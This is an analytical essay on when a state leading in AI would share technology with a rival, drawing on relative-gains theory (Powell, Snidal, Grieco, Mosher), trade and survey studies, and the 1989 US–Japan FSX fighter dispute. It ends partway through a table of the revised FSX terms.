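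Stafford and Trager examine how much verification their bargain needs. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It would be caught if it had an accident or made extensive use of anything it found. In some cases the laggard would still gain from cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or accidents are frequent or very harmful, secret research isn't worthwhile for the laggard, and the bargain holds even though the leader can't observe that research.

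In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The states then cannot tie each transfer to a new discovery, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This works for some parameter values, but bad luck can end it. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period and owes a transfer every third period, it has a 22 per cent chance of finding nothing between transfers. A few such intervals could use up its lead, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was cheating or had nothing left to give.

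The paper argues that a leader can hide only discoveries that it does not turn into products, and that this should not worry the laggard much, because it has already conceded the final race. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, assumes that a developer's internal capabilities earn profits and become visible after a delay. If so, a leader could use a hidden model during that delay to speed up its own research and widen the gap on which the laggard's threat depends.

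Stafford and Trager argue that a laggard could cheat on a large scale only through hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. Some small-scale cheating might even help by attracting laggards that would otherwise refuse an agreement. Their argument is plausible if progress requires very large computing centres, but less so if a small team with a good idea and borrowed chips could make an important discovery.

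### More than one laggard

The model has only two states, so the leader is certain to win if the laggard holds back. A third state that kept racing would take away much of what the leader gets in return for sharing. The leader would still give up half the value of every discovery it shared, and would still risk accidents and defeat. It could offer the third state the same terms, but the two laggards might be different distances behind, and a gap that suited one might not suit the other.

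The bargain also assumes that each government can control research in its own country. Stafford and Trager allow for private companies as long as the state has better access to their technology than its rival does. Such access may be enough for the leader, which only has to obtain discoveries and pass them on. The laggard has the harder task of stopping every company within its borders from doing the research it has promised to give up, even those that expect to profit from it.

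## The case that it depends on usable force and the number of rivals

A government can share AI with one state and refuse another while wanting the same thing in both cases. Economists likewise assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its prices to its circumstances. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes, realists and institutionalists instead made different assumptions about what states want, and evidence about what states do cannot settle a dispute over those assumptions.

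The third position is that sharing depends on states' circumstances, with their aim held constant. The two circumstances that have received most of the attention are whether a rival could profitably use its gains in a war and how many rivals there are.

### Powell's model

In Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, states care only about their own gains. They may still refuse a deal that gives a rival more, because that advantage can help the rival win a later war. A state that gains 3 units from the deal may eventually lose more than 3 as a result.

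Powell begins with two states that trade over two periods. In each period, a state can open its market, charge the tariff that suits it best, or close its market. Both do well if both markets are open, but each would do even better by charging a tariff while the other stays open. Neither opens its market in the last period because there is no future cooperation to protect. Cooperation in the first period is still possible, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because the last period can end with either moderate tariffs or closed markets. Closed markets are worse for both, so the threat of closure in the last period can deter each state from charging a tariff in the first.

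Powell then lets the states fight as well as trade, and their odds of winning depend on how much each gained earlier. If the losses expected from fighting are low enough to make war tempting, the states cannot sustain a deal with unequal gains, as realists expect. If those losses are too high, an unequal deal becomes possible again, as institutionalists expect. His model therefore includes both theories as special cases.

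The invented transfer shows how this works. Suppose the leader has 60 units of power and the laggard has 40, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total. They have divided a prize worth 100, such as disputed territory and control of trade routes, with 58 going to the leader and 42 to the laggard. The winner of a war would take all of it. The leader's 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 60, but fighting would do it damage worth 5, so it prefers keeping its 58 to a war worth 55. The laggard's 40 per cent chance is worth 40, so it prefers to keep its 42, even if war would leave it unharmed.

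The leader now makes the transfer, worth 3 to itself and 8 to the laggard, and both turn their gains into power. Power then stands at 63 to 48, and the laggard's chance of winning a war is 48/111, or about 43.2 per cent. If war costs the laggard 1, attacking is worth about 42.2, slightly more than the 42 it holds in peace. If war costs it 10, attacking is worth only about 33.2, and it stays at peace. The laggard gains by attacking only if war costs it less than about 1.24.

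If the laggard attacks after the transfer, the leader can expect 56.8 of the prize, minus its own cost of 5, plus the 3 units from the transfer, for a total of 54.8. It would have 58 if it refused to share, so it should refuse. If war is too costly for the laggard, sharing gives the leader 58 + 3 = 61, so it should share. Describing these choices with Grieco's formula would mean setting k at about 1.25 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the leader wanted the same thing in both.

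The example also assumes that all the gains become power. If only half of each state's gain becomes power, the laggard's chance of winning is 41.7 per cent, and it stays at peace even when the cost of war is 1. But the laggard's gain may convert more fully than the leader's, because the laggard receives AI itself, while the leader receives fewer accidents and some payment, which may add nothing to its armed forces. If the laggard converts all 8 units and the leader converts none, the laggard's chance is 44.4 per cent, and it does better by fighting whenever the cost of war is below about 2.4.

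A leader might also avoid war by making concessions. At a cost of 1, it could offer the laggard another 0.3 of the prize, which would make peace worth more to the laggard than war. The leader would then have 57.7 + 3 = 60.7, so sharing would still be better than refusing. This works only if the laggard doesn't later demand more. Conceded territory or technology may add to the laggard's strength, a problem that Fearon analysed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*.

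The laggard's choice also depends on how the leader shares the AI. If the leader provides it as a service and would cut it off in a war, the laggard would lose its continuing benefit of 8 by attacking, as well as its share of the prize. Peace would be worth 50 to the laggard, and war at most 43.2. The leader would not have this leverage if it transferred the weights, because it could no longer cut off access.

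In a later review essay, Powell (1994) traced the concern over relative gains to conditions such as the balance between attack and defence and the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations for defence make another less safe. A small change in the balance can outweigh the transfer in the example. If defenders' advantages cut an attacker's chance of victory by a tenth, the laggard's chance after the transfer is 38.9 per cent, and it would not attack even if war had no cost. If new technology raised an attacker's chance by a tenth, the laggard would attack at any cost below about 5.6. AI could shift the balance either way, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an army break into networks or help the networks' owners fix those weaknesses.

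### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

The United States and China can each expect to have some nuclear weapons left to strike back with after an attack. In the example, this would raise the damage from war above 100, the value of the whole prize. The laggard would then keep the peace even if AI made its victory certain. On Powell's reasoning, the United States should therefore worry much less about China's larger gain than it would have about a rival's in 1910.

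This applies less well to limited conflicts. A government might blockade an island or attack computer networks because it expects its rival not to answer with nuclear weapons. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which fear of nuclear war makes all-out war less likely but may make smaller conflicts seem safer. An American official can therefore trust nuclear deterrence and still object to sharing AI that would help China in a fight over Taiwan. But better odds of winning are worth less when the prize is smaller. If the prize in the example is 10 instead of 100, and the laggard holds 4.2 of it, war is worthwhile only if its cost is below about 0.12.

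AI might also weaken deterrence by helping a state find submarines and mobile missile launchers, intercept missiles, or disrupt the systems through which a government orders retaliation. The attacker's expected loss would then depend on the chance that the victim could still strike back. Suppose retaliation would do 1,000 of damage to the attacker, ten times the value of the prize, and war would do no other damage. With a 43.2 per cent chance of victory, the laggard gains from attacking only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1 in 800. If the AI that disarmed the leader also made victory certain, the laggard would gain whenever the chance of retaliation was below 5.8 per cent.

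Even 5.8 per cent requires great confidence in a system that nobody could have tested in a real nuclear war. But governments can become alarmed without such confidence, which could lead to the mistaken first strike that Kreps and colleagues described.

A leader also has to consider how the cost of war may change while the laggard still has what it received. Suppose war would cost the laggard 10 today, but AI might later reduce this to 1. If that happens, the leader would lose about 6.2 units of the prize when the laggard attacked, compared with a gain of 3 from sharing. The leader should therefore refuse to share only if it thinks the chance of such a fall is above about 48 per cent. If the leader could instead lose its entire 58 by sharing, a chance of about 5 per cent would be enough.

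On this reasoning, the United States has grounds to withhold a submarine-tracking system from China, whichever side would gain more from the deal. It has much weaker grounds to withhold tools that protect China's nuclear command networks, because those tools would make a successful first strike less likely. They could also reduce the danger that China would launch its missiles early for fear of losing them.

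### Power that a state uses without fighting

States can benefit from military strength without going to war. A government that expects to do badly in a fight may concede more in negotiations over fishing grounds, military bases or trade. Grieco's list of conditions includes a partner's ability to carry influence from one field into another, which also does not require a war.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) addresses part of this problem with a model of two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also help them get their way on other disputed issues. The states can agree to limit this competition, but only up to what Fearon calls the "war constraint", beyond which one of them would do better by fighting than by keeping to the agreement.

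The transfer can hurt the leader in this setting even if war is never worth fighting. Suppose the two states settle disputes worth 100 in proportion to their power. If the transfer moves power from 60–40 to 63–48, the laggard's share of them rises from 40 to 43.2. The leader loses 3.2 in negotiations and gains 3 from the transfer, so it should refuse by a narrow margin. If the disputes are worth less than 92.5, it should accept. The choice depends on how much the two states have to quarrel over, and nuclear weapons may do little to change that.

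An equal split would not fully solve the problem. If each state gained 5.5 units, power would stand at 65.5 to 45.5, and the laggard's share would still rise, to 41 per cent. The shares would stay the same only if the laggard gained 2 units for every 3 the leader gained. Few laggards would be likely to accept such terms if they had a realistic alternative.

Military spending can make an attack more attractive. In the usual account of the security dilemma, peaceful states arm because they are unsure whether others want their territory. Fearon described another mechanism, in which arming to deter an attack makes peace itself less valuable. Suppose the laggard holds 42 of the prize but has to spend 5 on arms, leaving it with 37. If a war would settle the dispute and end this spending, attacking after the transfer is worthwhile at any cost below about 6.2, instead of 1.2. The leader then has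 to arm more heavily to deter it, which reduces what the leader gets from peace. In a correction to the article, Fearon also specified that when states compete over issues and choose their arms at the same time, a state tends to arm more if the other comes to value territory more.

A deal on AI could raise or lower this spending. If the deal includes limits on weapons that both sides can check, and these limits let them spend less, peace becomes more valuable to both. A leader should therefore consider how the transfer would affect both states' military budgets as well as their chances in a war.

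Powell's condition applies better to war than to rivalry in general. Where fighting would do more harm than good, a leader has no reason to fear that the laggard will use its gain to attack, but the gain may still force the leader to concede more in negotiations.

### Snidal's argument about numbers

A leader with several rivals may lose ground to one of them by sharing but gain ground on all the others. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but argued that this effect is much weaker when there are more than two.

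Suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others. In the invented transfer, the leader gains 3, the laggard gains 8 and everyone else gains nothing. With n states in total, the leader's relative gain is

3 − 8/(n − 1)

With two states, the leader's relative gain is −5. With three it is −1, because the laggard's gain of 8 and the bystander's 0 average 4. With four it is about 0.3, and it keeps rising towards 3 as more states join. A leader that cared only about its relative gain would therefore refuse the transfer with two or three states but make it with four.

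If the leader also values its own gain, as in Grieco's formula, even fewer states are enough to change its decision. With two states, the leader refuses when k is above 0.6. With three, it refuses only when k is above 3, and with four it always accepts.

Refusing also becomes riskier when the laggard can go elsewhere. Suppose there are three states, and the third will make the transfer if the leader refuses. The leader then gains nothing, while the laggard gains 8 units and the third state gains 3, so the leader's relative gain is −5.5. If the leader made the transfer itself, its relative gain would be −1. Snidal argued that states that don't cooperate fall behind those that do, so even a state that wants only to keep its place may do best by joining in.

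Snidal also found that concern for relative gains matters far less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose two governments have to choose a format for warning each other about dangerous faults in AI systems, and each gains 4 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. If each state values an outcome at its own gain minus r times the other's, where r runs from 0 (no concern about relative gains) to 1 (concern about nothing else), matching formats are worth 4 − 4r to each. That is more than the 0 they get from mismatched formats unless r is 1.

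Rivals should find it harder to agree on exchanging research than on warning systems, because each could gain an advantage by withholding some of its research. Suppose each state gains 4 if both share, but if only one shares, the state that withholds gains 3 and the other gains 1. A state that considers only its own gain will share if it expects the other to do so, since 4 is more than 3. If it also subtracts r times its rival's gain, sharing is worth 4 − 4r and withholding is worth 3 − r, so withholding is better once r is above one third.

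Snidal added that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. For example, a leading state might share freely with minor powers but refuse to share with its main rival.

### Objections from Grieco and Mosher

In the 1993 exchange that Grieco and colleagues published, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Much can depend on such assumptions. Using an average, for example, gives every other state the same weight, so the United States would mind a gain by Portugal as much as an equal gain by China, which no American government does.

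Suppose instead that the leader puts 90 per cent of the weight on the laggard and divides the other 10 per cent among the remaining states, which gain nothing. Its relative gain is 3 − 0.9 × 8 = −4.2, whether there are three states or a hundred. Adding states raises the leader's relative gain only if it reduces the weight on the laggard. In this example, the leader's relative gain from sharing is positive only if that weight is below 37.5 per cent.

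Snidal defended his analysis with a further proof. According to the exchange, this proof did not need the assumptions that concerned Grieco, and it supported Snidal's central result that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. Powell discussed in his reply when it helps to explain states' behaviour by what they want and when by the constraints they face. Both said they were working towards a theory that drew on realism and institutionalism and was closely sensitive to context.

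Grieco's complaint has more force against the simple average than against the argument that a refusal may send the laggard to another supplier. Suppose, as before, that 90 per cent of the leader's concern is on the laggard and that a third state will make the transfer if the leader won't. The leader's relative gain from refusing is then −(0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3) = −7.5, worse than the −4.2 it gets by sharing. The number of states can therefore matter a great deal even to a leader that fears only one of them.

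Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now come mainly from the break-up of existing ones. If both are true, concern over relative gains can still hinder cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

With power at 60 to 40, the leader's 3 units are a 5 per cent gain and the laggard's 8 are a 20 per cent gain. The leader's gain relative to the average of the other states is 5 − 20/(n − 1) percentage points, where n is the number of states. This is negative with fewer than five states, zero with five and positive with six or more.

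| Number of states | Average of others, in units | Average of others, in percentage points | 90% of weight on the laggard, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −15 | not applicable |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | −4.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −4.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1 | −4.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.8 | −4.2 |

The figures are based on each new state gaining nothing from the transfer. If the laggard instead splits into two states with 20 units of power each, and they divide the transfer equally, each gains 4 units, or 20 per cent. The other states' average gain is still 20 per cent, so the leader's relative gain stays at −15 points even though there are now three states instead of two. Mosher used this kind of reasoning to make predictions about the break-up of the Soviet Union and about states that merge, as in the European Union.

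Mosher's point about percentages is persuasive for AI, since a state's chances in a conflict probably depend more on ratios than on differences. The point about break-ups applies less well because new AI powers would mostly be existing countries that had built or bought more computing power and trained more engineers. The old leader and laggard would still exist.

### How many AI powers count

Whether AI is a contest between two states or many depends partly on which state is assessing its rivals. For the United States, China is the only state with both advanced AI and armed forces that could challenge it across a wide region. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and capable researchers, but they are allies. India has many engineers, and the Gulf states have money and energy for computing centres, but the United States has little reason to fear that either would use AI against it. China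 therefore almost certainly has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight in American calculations, so Snidal's average is little reassurance to the United States.

China has more potential opponents than the United States does. American allies in Europe and Asia could add their AI capability to that of the United States, and India has nuclear weapons and a disputed border with China. But many of these opponents might act together, in which case they would count as one large rival. European governments compete with both China and the United States but depend on American models, so they may gain more by pooling their work than they would lose by letting a neighbour get slightly ahead.

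Concern over a single rival can even encourage sharing with everyone else. If the United States makes the invented transfer to a Gulf state instead of China, and puts 90 per cent of the weight on China's gains and 10 per cent on the Gulf state's, its relative gain is 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.2. If some of the technology then leaks to China, the United States still comes out ahead as long as China gets less than about 31 per cent of the 8 units. Snidal expected this pattern among a few central states, and it explains why a government might share chips with a third country but insist on guarding the buildings that house them.

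Other countries matter more to the American decision as possible suppliers to China. On the earlier figures, a leader that cares only about relative gains gets −4.2 by sharing. Refusing gets it 0 if nobody else supplies the laggard and −7.5 if somebody does. It should therefore share if it thinks there is more than a 56 per cent chance that somebody else will supply the laggard. Suppose each possible supplier has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will is 49 per cent with three possible suppliers, so the leader should refuse, and 59 per cent with four, so it should share.

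Frontier AI still has fewer than four independent suppliers. The strongest models outside China come from American companies, which compete with one another, but a single government can restrict what they all sell abroad. For advanced chips, Washington also needs the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make the chips or supply essential machines, materials and memory. These governments don't decide independently, because the United States can press them all at once. Washington and its partners can therefore withhold the newest models and chips, at least for a time. Withholding older or more specialised systems is much harder, because companies in many countries can build them.

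Open-weight developers complicate the count because they can supply every state at once without making a deal with any. If models that anyone can download already give the laggard 6 of the 8 units, the transfer adds only 2. If the leader still gained 3, its relative gain would be 1 even with no other rivals. But the laggard would give less in return for something it mostly had already. If the leader's gain fell in the same proportion as the laggard's, to 0.75, its relative gain would be −1.25 and the objection to sharing would return, although the amounts at stake would be small.

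Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models, but this does not give China another outside supplier. Their models are evidence that China can already build much of what the United States might offer. An American or European company that published a model stronger than any in China would be an outside supplier, and Washington could then lose the benefit of refusing to share without any foreign government deciding to supply China.

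## How to tell fear of losing ground from other reasons to refuse

A government may refuse to share AI with a rival for reasons other than relative gains. It might expect the rival to break the agreement, or fear that criminals or terrorists will steal the technology. Its leaders might dislike the rival, or want to protect companies at home that would lose customers. American dealings with China are hard to interpret because all of these motives favour refusal. Officials' own explanations are weak evidence, since a government may prefer to give the reason that sounds best.

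Changing the terms of a deal can help distinguish these motives. Suppose the hypothetical transfer, worth 3 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, comes with perfect inspections, no risk of theft, and full compensation for any company that loses business. A leader that had refused because it feared cheating or misuse, or wanted to protect its companies, would now accept, but one that feared losing ground would still refuse if k, the weight it puts on the gap in gains, was above 0.6.

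A leader that disliked the laggard might also refuse this deal. Reversing the gains would help to tell dislike from fear of losing ground. If the leader gained 8 and the laggard 3, a leader worried about its position should accept, but a hostile one might still refuse to let the laggard gain 3.

| Reason for refusing | Change that should lead to acceptance | Change that should make little difference |
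|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing ground | A smaller gain for the laggard | Better inspections |
| Fear of cheating | Better inspections | A smaller gain for the laggard |
| Fear of misuse by third parties | Better protection against theft | A smaller gain for the laggard |
| Dislike of the laggard | A different partner | Reversing the gains |
| Domestic interests | Compensation for those who would lose | Better inspections |

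How a government treats its allies can also indicate why it refuses to share with a rival. If it fears misuse by third parties, it should be more willing to share with a rival that guards its computers well than with an ally that doesn't. If it is protecting its companies, it should be wary of any country with strong competitors, however friendly.

Extreme hostility can make people accept a loss in order to harm a rival. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) retell an Eastern European folk tale in which God grants the peasant Vladimir a wish but will give his neighbour Ivan twice as much. Vladimir asks to lose an eye, so that Ivan will lose both. Under Grieco's formula, losing 1 to make a rival lose 2 is worthwhile only if k is above 1. A leader with a k of 0.8 would refuse the invented transfer but would not make Vladimir's choice.

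We can learn little from a single decision about how much a state minds its rival's gains. If a leader accepts the invented transfer, its k could be anything up to 0.6. If it then refuses an otherwise identical transfer in which the laggard gets 12, its k must be between 0.33 and 0.6.

### Trade between allies and enemies

Trade makes both partners richer, and each can spend some of the extra income on weapons. In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) argued that states should therefore trade more freely with allies, whose weapons they have less reason to fear. Using eighty years of data starting in 1905, they found that allies traded more with each other. The effect was stronger when the world had two dominant powers than when it had several.

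Fear of losing ground would explain this pattern, but so would other motives. Allies usually trust and like one another more than rivals do, and governments may choose allies among the countries they already trade with. Dislike explains the difference between the two kinds of period less well, because it should hinder trade in both. But the data contain only one long period with two dominant powers, the Cold War, when ideology also divided the blocs. The link between alliances and trade is also less certain than it looks, as Long (2003) noted in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that earlier studies of it had reached inconsistent results.

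Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, objected that earlier studies exaggerated relative-gains seeking because they did not separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to increase prosperity. For example, a government may restrict imports from a rival to keep a profitable industry at home, and would do so even if war were impossible. Mastanduno's evidence of relative-gains seeking in American policy towards Japan, an ally, is open to the same objection.

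Liberman examined two pairs of states that later fought each other: Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second. Both cases suggested that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several major powers. The United States, for example, was still selling oil to Japan in early 1941, more than three years into Japan's war with China. These findings are less reassuring about AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Liberman's argument depends partly on states being able to change allies easily when there are several major powers, and neither country could find another partner as powerful in AI.

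Even war does not always stop trade. *Sleeping with the Enemy* followed trade between seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that war had no significant effect on it in most cases. With so few pairs, the study could have missed some real effects. Where trade continued, governments may still have worried about their enemies' gains but cared more about something else, such as tax revenue or pressure from merchants.

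The products a state stops selling to an enemy reveal more about its motives than the amount it sells. According to *Trade in War*, a state at war has reason to ban a product only if the enemy can turn it to military use during that war and the state can do without the revenue. A state acting out of hatred would have no reason to be so selective. Similarly, if a leading state withheld AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks but freely sold translation software, dislike of its rival would not explain the choice well.

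Trade in goods is an imperfect guide to sharing AI. A country that buys oil uses it up and has to buy more, so the seller can cut off supply when relations worsen. A state that leads in AI cannot take back model weights or training methods once it has shared them, so it might refuse to share them with an enemy even if it would trade goods with that enemy until just before a war.

### Experiments with individuals

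Researchers can vary a deal's terms more easily in a survey than in real life. Rousseau (2002) found in *Motivations for Choice* that how much people cared about relative gains depended on their own beliefs, their opponent and the situation. In one experiment, Rousseau asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small economic gains to the United States and major ones to another country. Each person was told that the other country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada. People were more likely to support an agreement with Russia or Canada than one with China or Japan.

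Military threat does not explain this well, since Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and Japan was an American ally with none. Respondents may have been thinking about competition for jobs and markets instead. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, point out that the experiment tested the effect of the partner's identity, not of relative gains, because the partner gained more in every version.

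An experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) used twelve hypothetical scenarios that varied who gained more from trade and who the trading partner was. Americans were most in favour of trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a country that was both wealthy and an enemy. This is close to what Grieco would predict, although dislike of an enemy could account for part of it.

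Mutz and Kim surveyed 2,350 Americans in December 2013. Each read about a trade policy under which the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the reverse happened, or both gained. In the two groups where the United States gained, average support was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. On the whole, people did not mind whether the partner gained too.

The respondents cared much more about jobs at home. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Only 22 per cent were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. An AI deal that cost American jobs could therefore be unpopular whatever its effect on China's power.

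Some respondents did prefer policies that hurt the partner, including people who valued hierarchy over equality and people who already believed that trade creates jobs in one country at the other's expense. Neorealists attribute concern over relative gains to the insecurity of states, which is the same for all Americans. If only some Americans have this concern, a government's choice may depend partly on the beliefs of whoever is in office.

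Yeung and Quek suspected that Mutz and Kim had found no overall difference because two reactions cancelled out. Some people may have liked the thought of the partner falling behind, while others felt sorry for foreigners who lost their jobs. To avoid this, Yeung and Quek described a deal in which both countries would gain.

In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, 1,733 Americans took an online survey about removing import limits. Some read that this would benefit the citizens of both countries, and about half of these also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more. The other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6.

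| Partner | Average support, nothing said about who gains more | Average support, partner gains more | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.40 | 3.69 | 0.71 |
| Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | 0.29 |

These figures help to separate dislike from concern over relative gains. When respondents read nothing about who would gain more, support was 0.49 lower for China than for Country X, probably because of dislike or distrust. A larger gain for the partner reduced support by 0.29 for Country X. The drop was 0.42 larger for China, as expected if people mind a rival's gains most. But this extra drop is uncertain, because with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in ten.

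People who read that China would gain more still supported the deal on average, with a mean of 3.69 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Their concern was real but usually too weak to make them oppose it. Yeung and Quek did not say how much each side would gain, so nobody can calculate k from their results.

Other respondents read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. In Grieco's formula, a partner's losses make a deal more valuable. If the leader gains 3 and the laggard loses 8, the deal is worth 3 + 11k to the leader. Yet support fell by 0.57 when people learned that China's losses would be greater than American gains, and by 0.80 when the partner was Country X. The share of respondents who gave concern for others as their reason rose by 16 percentage points when the partner was China. These answers fit Grieco's description of states as wanting to keep their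 position, but not necessarily widen their lead, better than they fit his formula.

### Fairness

People may also object to unequal gains because they think them unfair. *Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2021) found in a national survey experiment that aversion to inequality affects Americans' views of trade deals that benefit both countries. Someone who dislikes inequality in itself should object whether a deal is worth 8 to the United States and 3 to China or the reverse, while someone who fears losing ground should object only if China gets the 8. Yeung and Quek did not test a deal in which Americans gained more, so the fall of 0.29 for Country X could come from either motive.

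Fairness can also mean that people should get what they deserve, which *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) calls equity, as distinct from equality. People who cared about equality tended to support policies that benefited both sides, while those who cared about equity tended to favour maximising relative gains. Differences in party and ideology did not account for this. An American who cares about equity might refuse to share AI because American companies did the research and China did not help to pay for it. If China paid a fair share of that cost, this objection would disappear, but the transfer would add just as much to China's power.

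ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a new analysis of the 2,674 white and Black respondents to the survey in Brutger and Rathbun's *Fairness According to Whom?* The two groups differed in how much they worried about falling behind. ProMarket attributes such differences to largely separate social networks, which foster different ideas of fairness. A foreign military threat would be the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

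### Testing the motives on AI

All these surveys asked Americans about trade. An experiment on AI could vary the gains, the partner and the inspections separately, and include Chinese respondents. Some people would read about a transfer worth 3 to their own country and 8 to the other, and others would read about the reverse. Half of each group would also read that inspectors could detect any breach. If people supported the deal that favored their own country but opposed the other deal even with perfect inspections, fear of losing ground would be the best explanation. If inspections removed most of the opposition, the best explanation would be fear of cheating.

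How the question presents the numbers could change the answers. In two prisoner's dilemma experiments, Mulford and Berejikian (2002), in *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics*, found that ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as absolute differences did. If people judge AI deals the same way, a deal will look worse when they are told the laggard gains 8 and the leader 3 than when they are told the leader will still be ahead by 103 to 88.

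Governments may also choose differently from the public. Survey respondents are told that both countries will gain, but officials have to estimate this and answer for any mistake. Yeung and Quek described gains in citizens' welfare, which may have kept respondents from thinking about military uses. Officials considering AI would think about those uses from the start, so the surveys may understate how much officials care about relative gains.

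Changes in how much a government shares can help show whether it fears losing ground. Suppose a leading state shared more whenever its lead grew and less whenever its lead shrank, while inspections, relations with the trailing state and pressure from domestic companies stayed the same. Fear of losing ground would explain that pattern, while motives that depend on those three factors would not.

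## The FSX fighter dispute between the United States and Japan

In 1989 many members of Congress tried to stop the United States from helping Japan build a fighter aircraft, the FSX, because they thought Japan would gain too much from the project. They feared that Japan would use what it learned to compete with Boeing in selling airliners, as it had already taken markets for television sets and semiconductors from other American companies. The two countries were allies, and the critics did not expect a war.

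### From a Japanese fighter to a modified F-16

In 1985 Japan's government tentatively approved a plan to develop its first world-class fighter since the Second World War. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history from the research organisation RAND, describes how American aircraft makers complained to the Pentagon, which set out that summer to stop the plan. Pentagon officials expected a Japanese fighter to cost several times as much as an American one and perform worse, wasting money that Japan could spend on the common defence. They also thought that a Japan able to design its own advanced weapons might follow American policy less closely and would alarm China and South Korea.

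The Pentagon preferred that Japan buy American fighters or build them under licence. In October 1987 the two sides agreed to jointly modify the F-16, a General Dynamics fighter, and they signed a detailed agreement in November 1988. Japan would pay for all the development, and American companies would do 40 per cent of the work. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, valued that share at about $480 million out of $1.2 billion in its report *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*. Pentagon officials expected American companies to get a similar share of production, worth about $2.8 billion, but the agreement did not specify a percentage.

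Technology was supposed to flow in both directions. Japan had to hand over, free of charge, whatever it developed from F-16 technology. The Americans were most interested in the wing, for which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to harden large carbon-fibre parts together in one piece. General Dynamics would learn the method by making two of the six sets of wings for the prototypes.

Four electronic systems that Japan was developing by itself, including the radar, fell outside this rule, but American companies could pay for access to them. The radar's antenna consisted of many small modules that sent and received signals. American prototypes of such an antenna used about 2,000 modules at $8,300 each, so one antenna cost roughly as much as an F-16. Pentagon experts hoped that Japanese companies had found a cheaper way to make the modules.

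### The critics' argument

Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator in the Reagan administration, attacked the agreement in the *Washington Post* on 29 January 1989 under the headline "Giving Japan a Handout". He argued that Japan was less interested in defence than in catching up with the American aircraft industry, and that the United States would be creating a strong competitor in its best export industry in return for "a relative pittance in subcontract fees". He also doubted that Japan's own technology was advanced, or that General Dynamics would get it if it was.

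This argument holds even if Americans care only about their own gains. Suppose American companies made a 10 per cent profit on $3.3 billion of FSX work, or $330 million, and a Japanese airliner industry would eventually cost them $10 billion in profits. The deal would leave them worse off if it raised the chance of such an industry emerging by more than 3.3 percentage points. Powell's model treats the risk of war in the same way.

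Some critics were willing to give up the American share of the work altogether. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter*, Representative Mel Levine said of the Japanese, "Even their going their own way would be less harmful". He argued that joint production would give Japan a foothold in the airliner market. A state with a high k in Grieco's formula would make the same choice, but so would a state that cared only about its own future sales.

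Other objections had little to do with relative gains. Makin, in *For Both Sides, FSX Deal Shouldn't Fly*, called the deal bad policy for Japan as well as the United States. Many in Congress worried about jobs and the trade deficit, and some senators wanted Japan to buy 50 or 60 finished F-16s first. Government departments also quarreled. GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment Program* (1989) found that the Defense and State Departments had negotiated the deal without consulting the Commerce Department.

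### The revised terms

President George H. W. Bush, who had taken office in January, ordered a review by Commerce and the Pentagon. According to press accounts that Lorell cites, Trade Representative Carla Hills and White House Chief of Staff John Sununu wanted to cancel the project and sell Japan finished F-16s. Secretary of State James Baker wanted to leave the agreement as it was. Bush sided with Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher, who wanted to keep the project but tighten its terms.

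The hardest question was whether to share the F-16's software. The plane's flight-control computer turns the pilot's commands into movements of the wings and tail, and aircraft makers were planning similar systems for new airliners. Its source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and change, would have shown Japanese engineers how the Americans had designed the system. The mission computer, which coordinates the radar, weapons and cockpit displays, seemed less useful to an airliner maker.

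Japan objected to reopening a signed agreement but conceded nearly every point. On 29 April 1989, the two governments exchanged letters setting out the new terms.

| Item | What the two governments decided |
|---|---|
| Production work | American companies get about 40 per cent |
| Flight-control source code | The United States keeps it; Japan can take finished software from General Dynamics or write its own |
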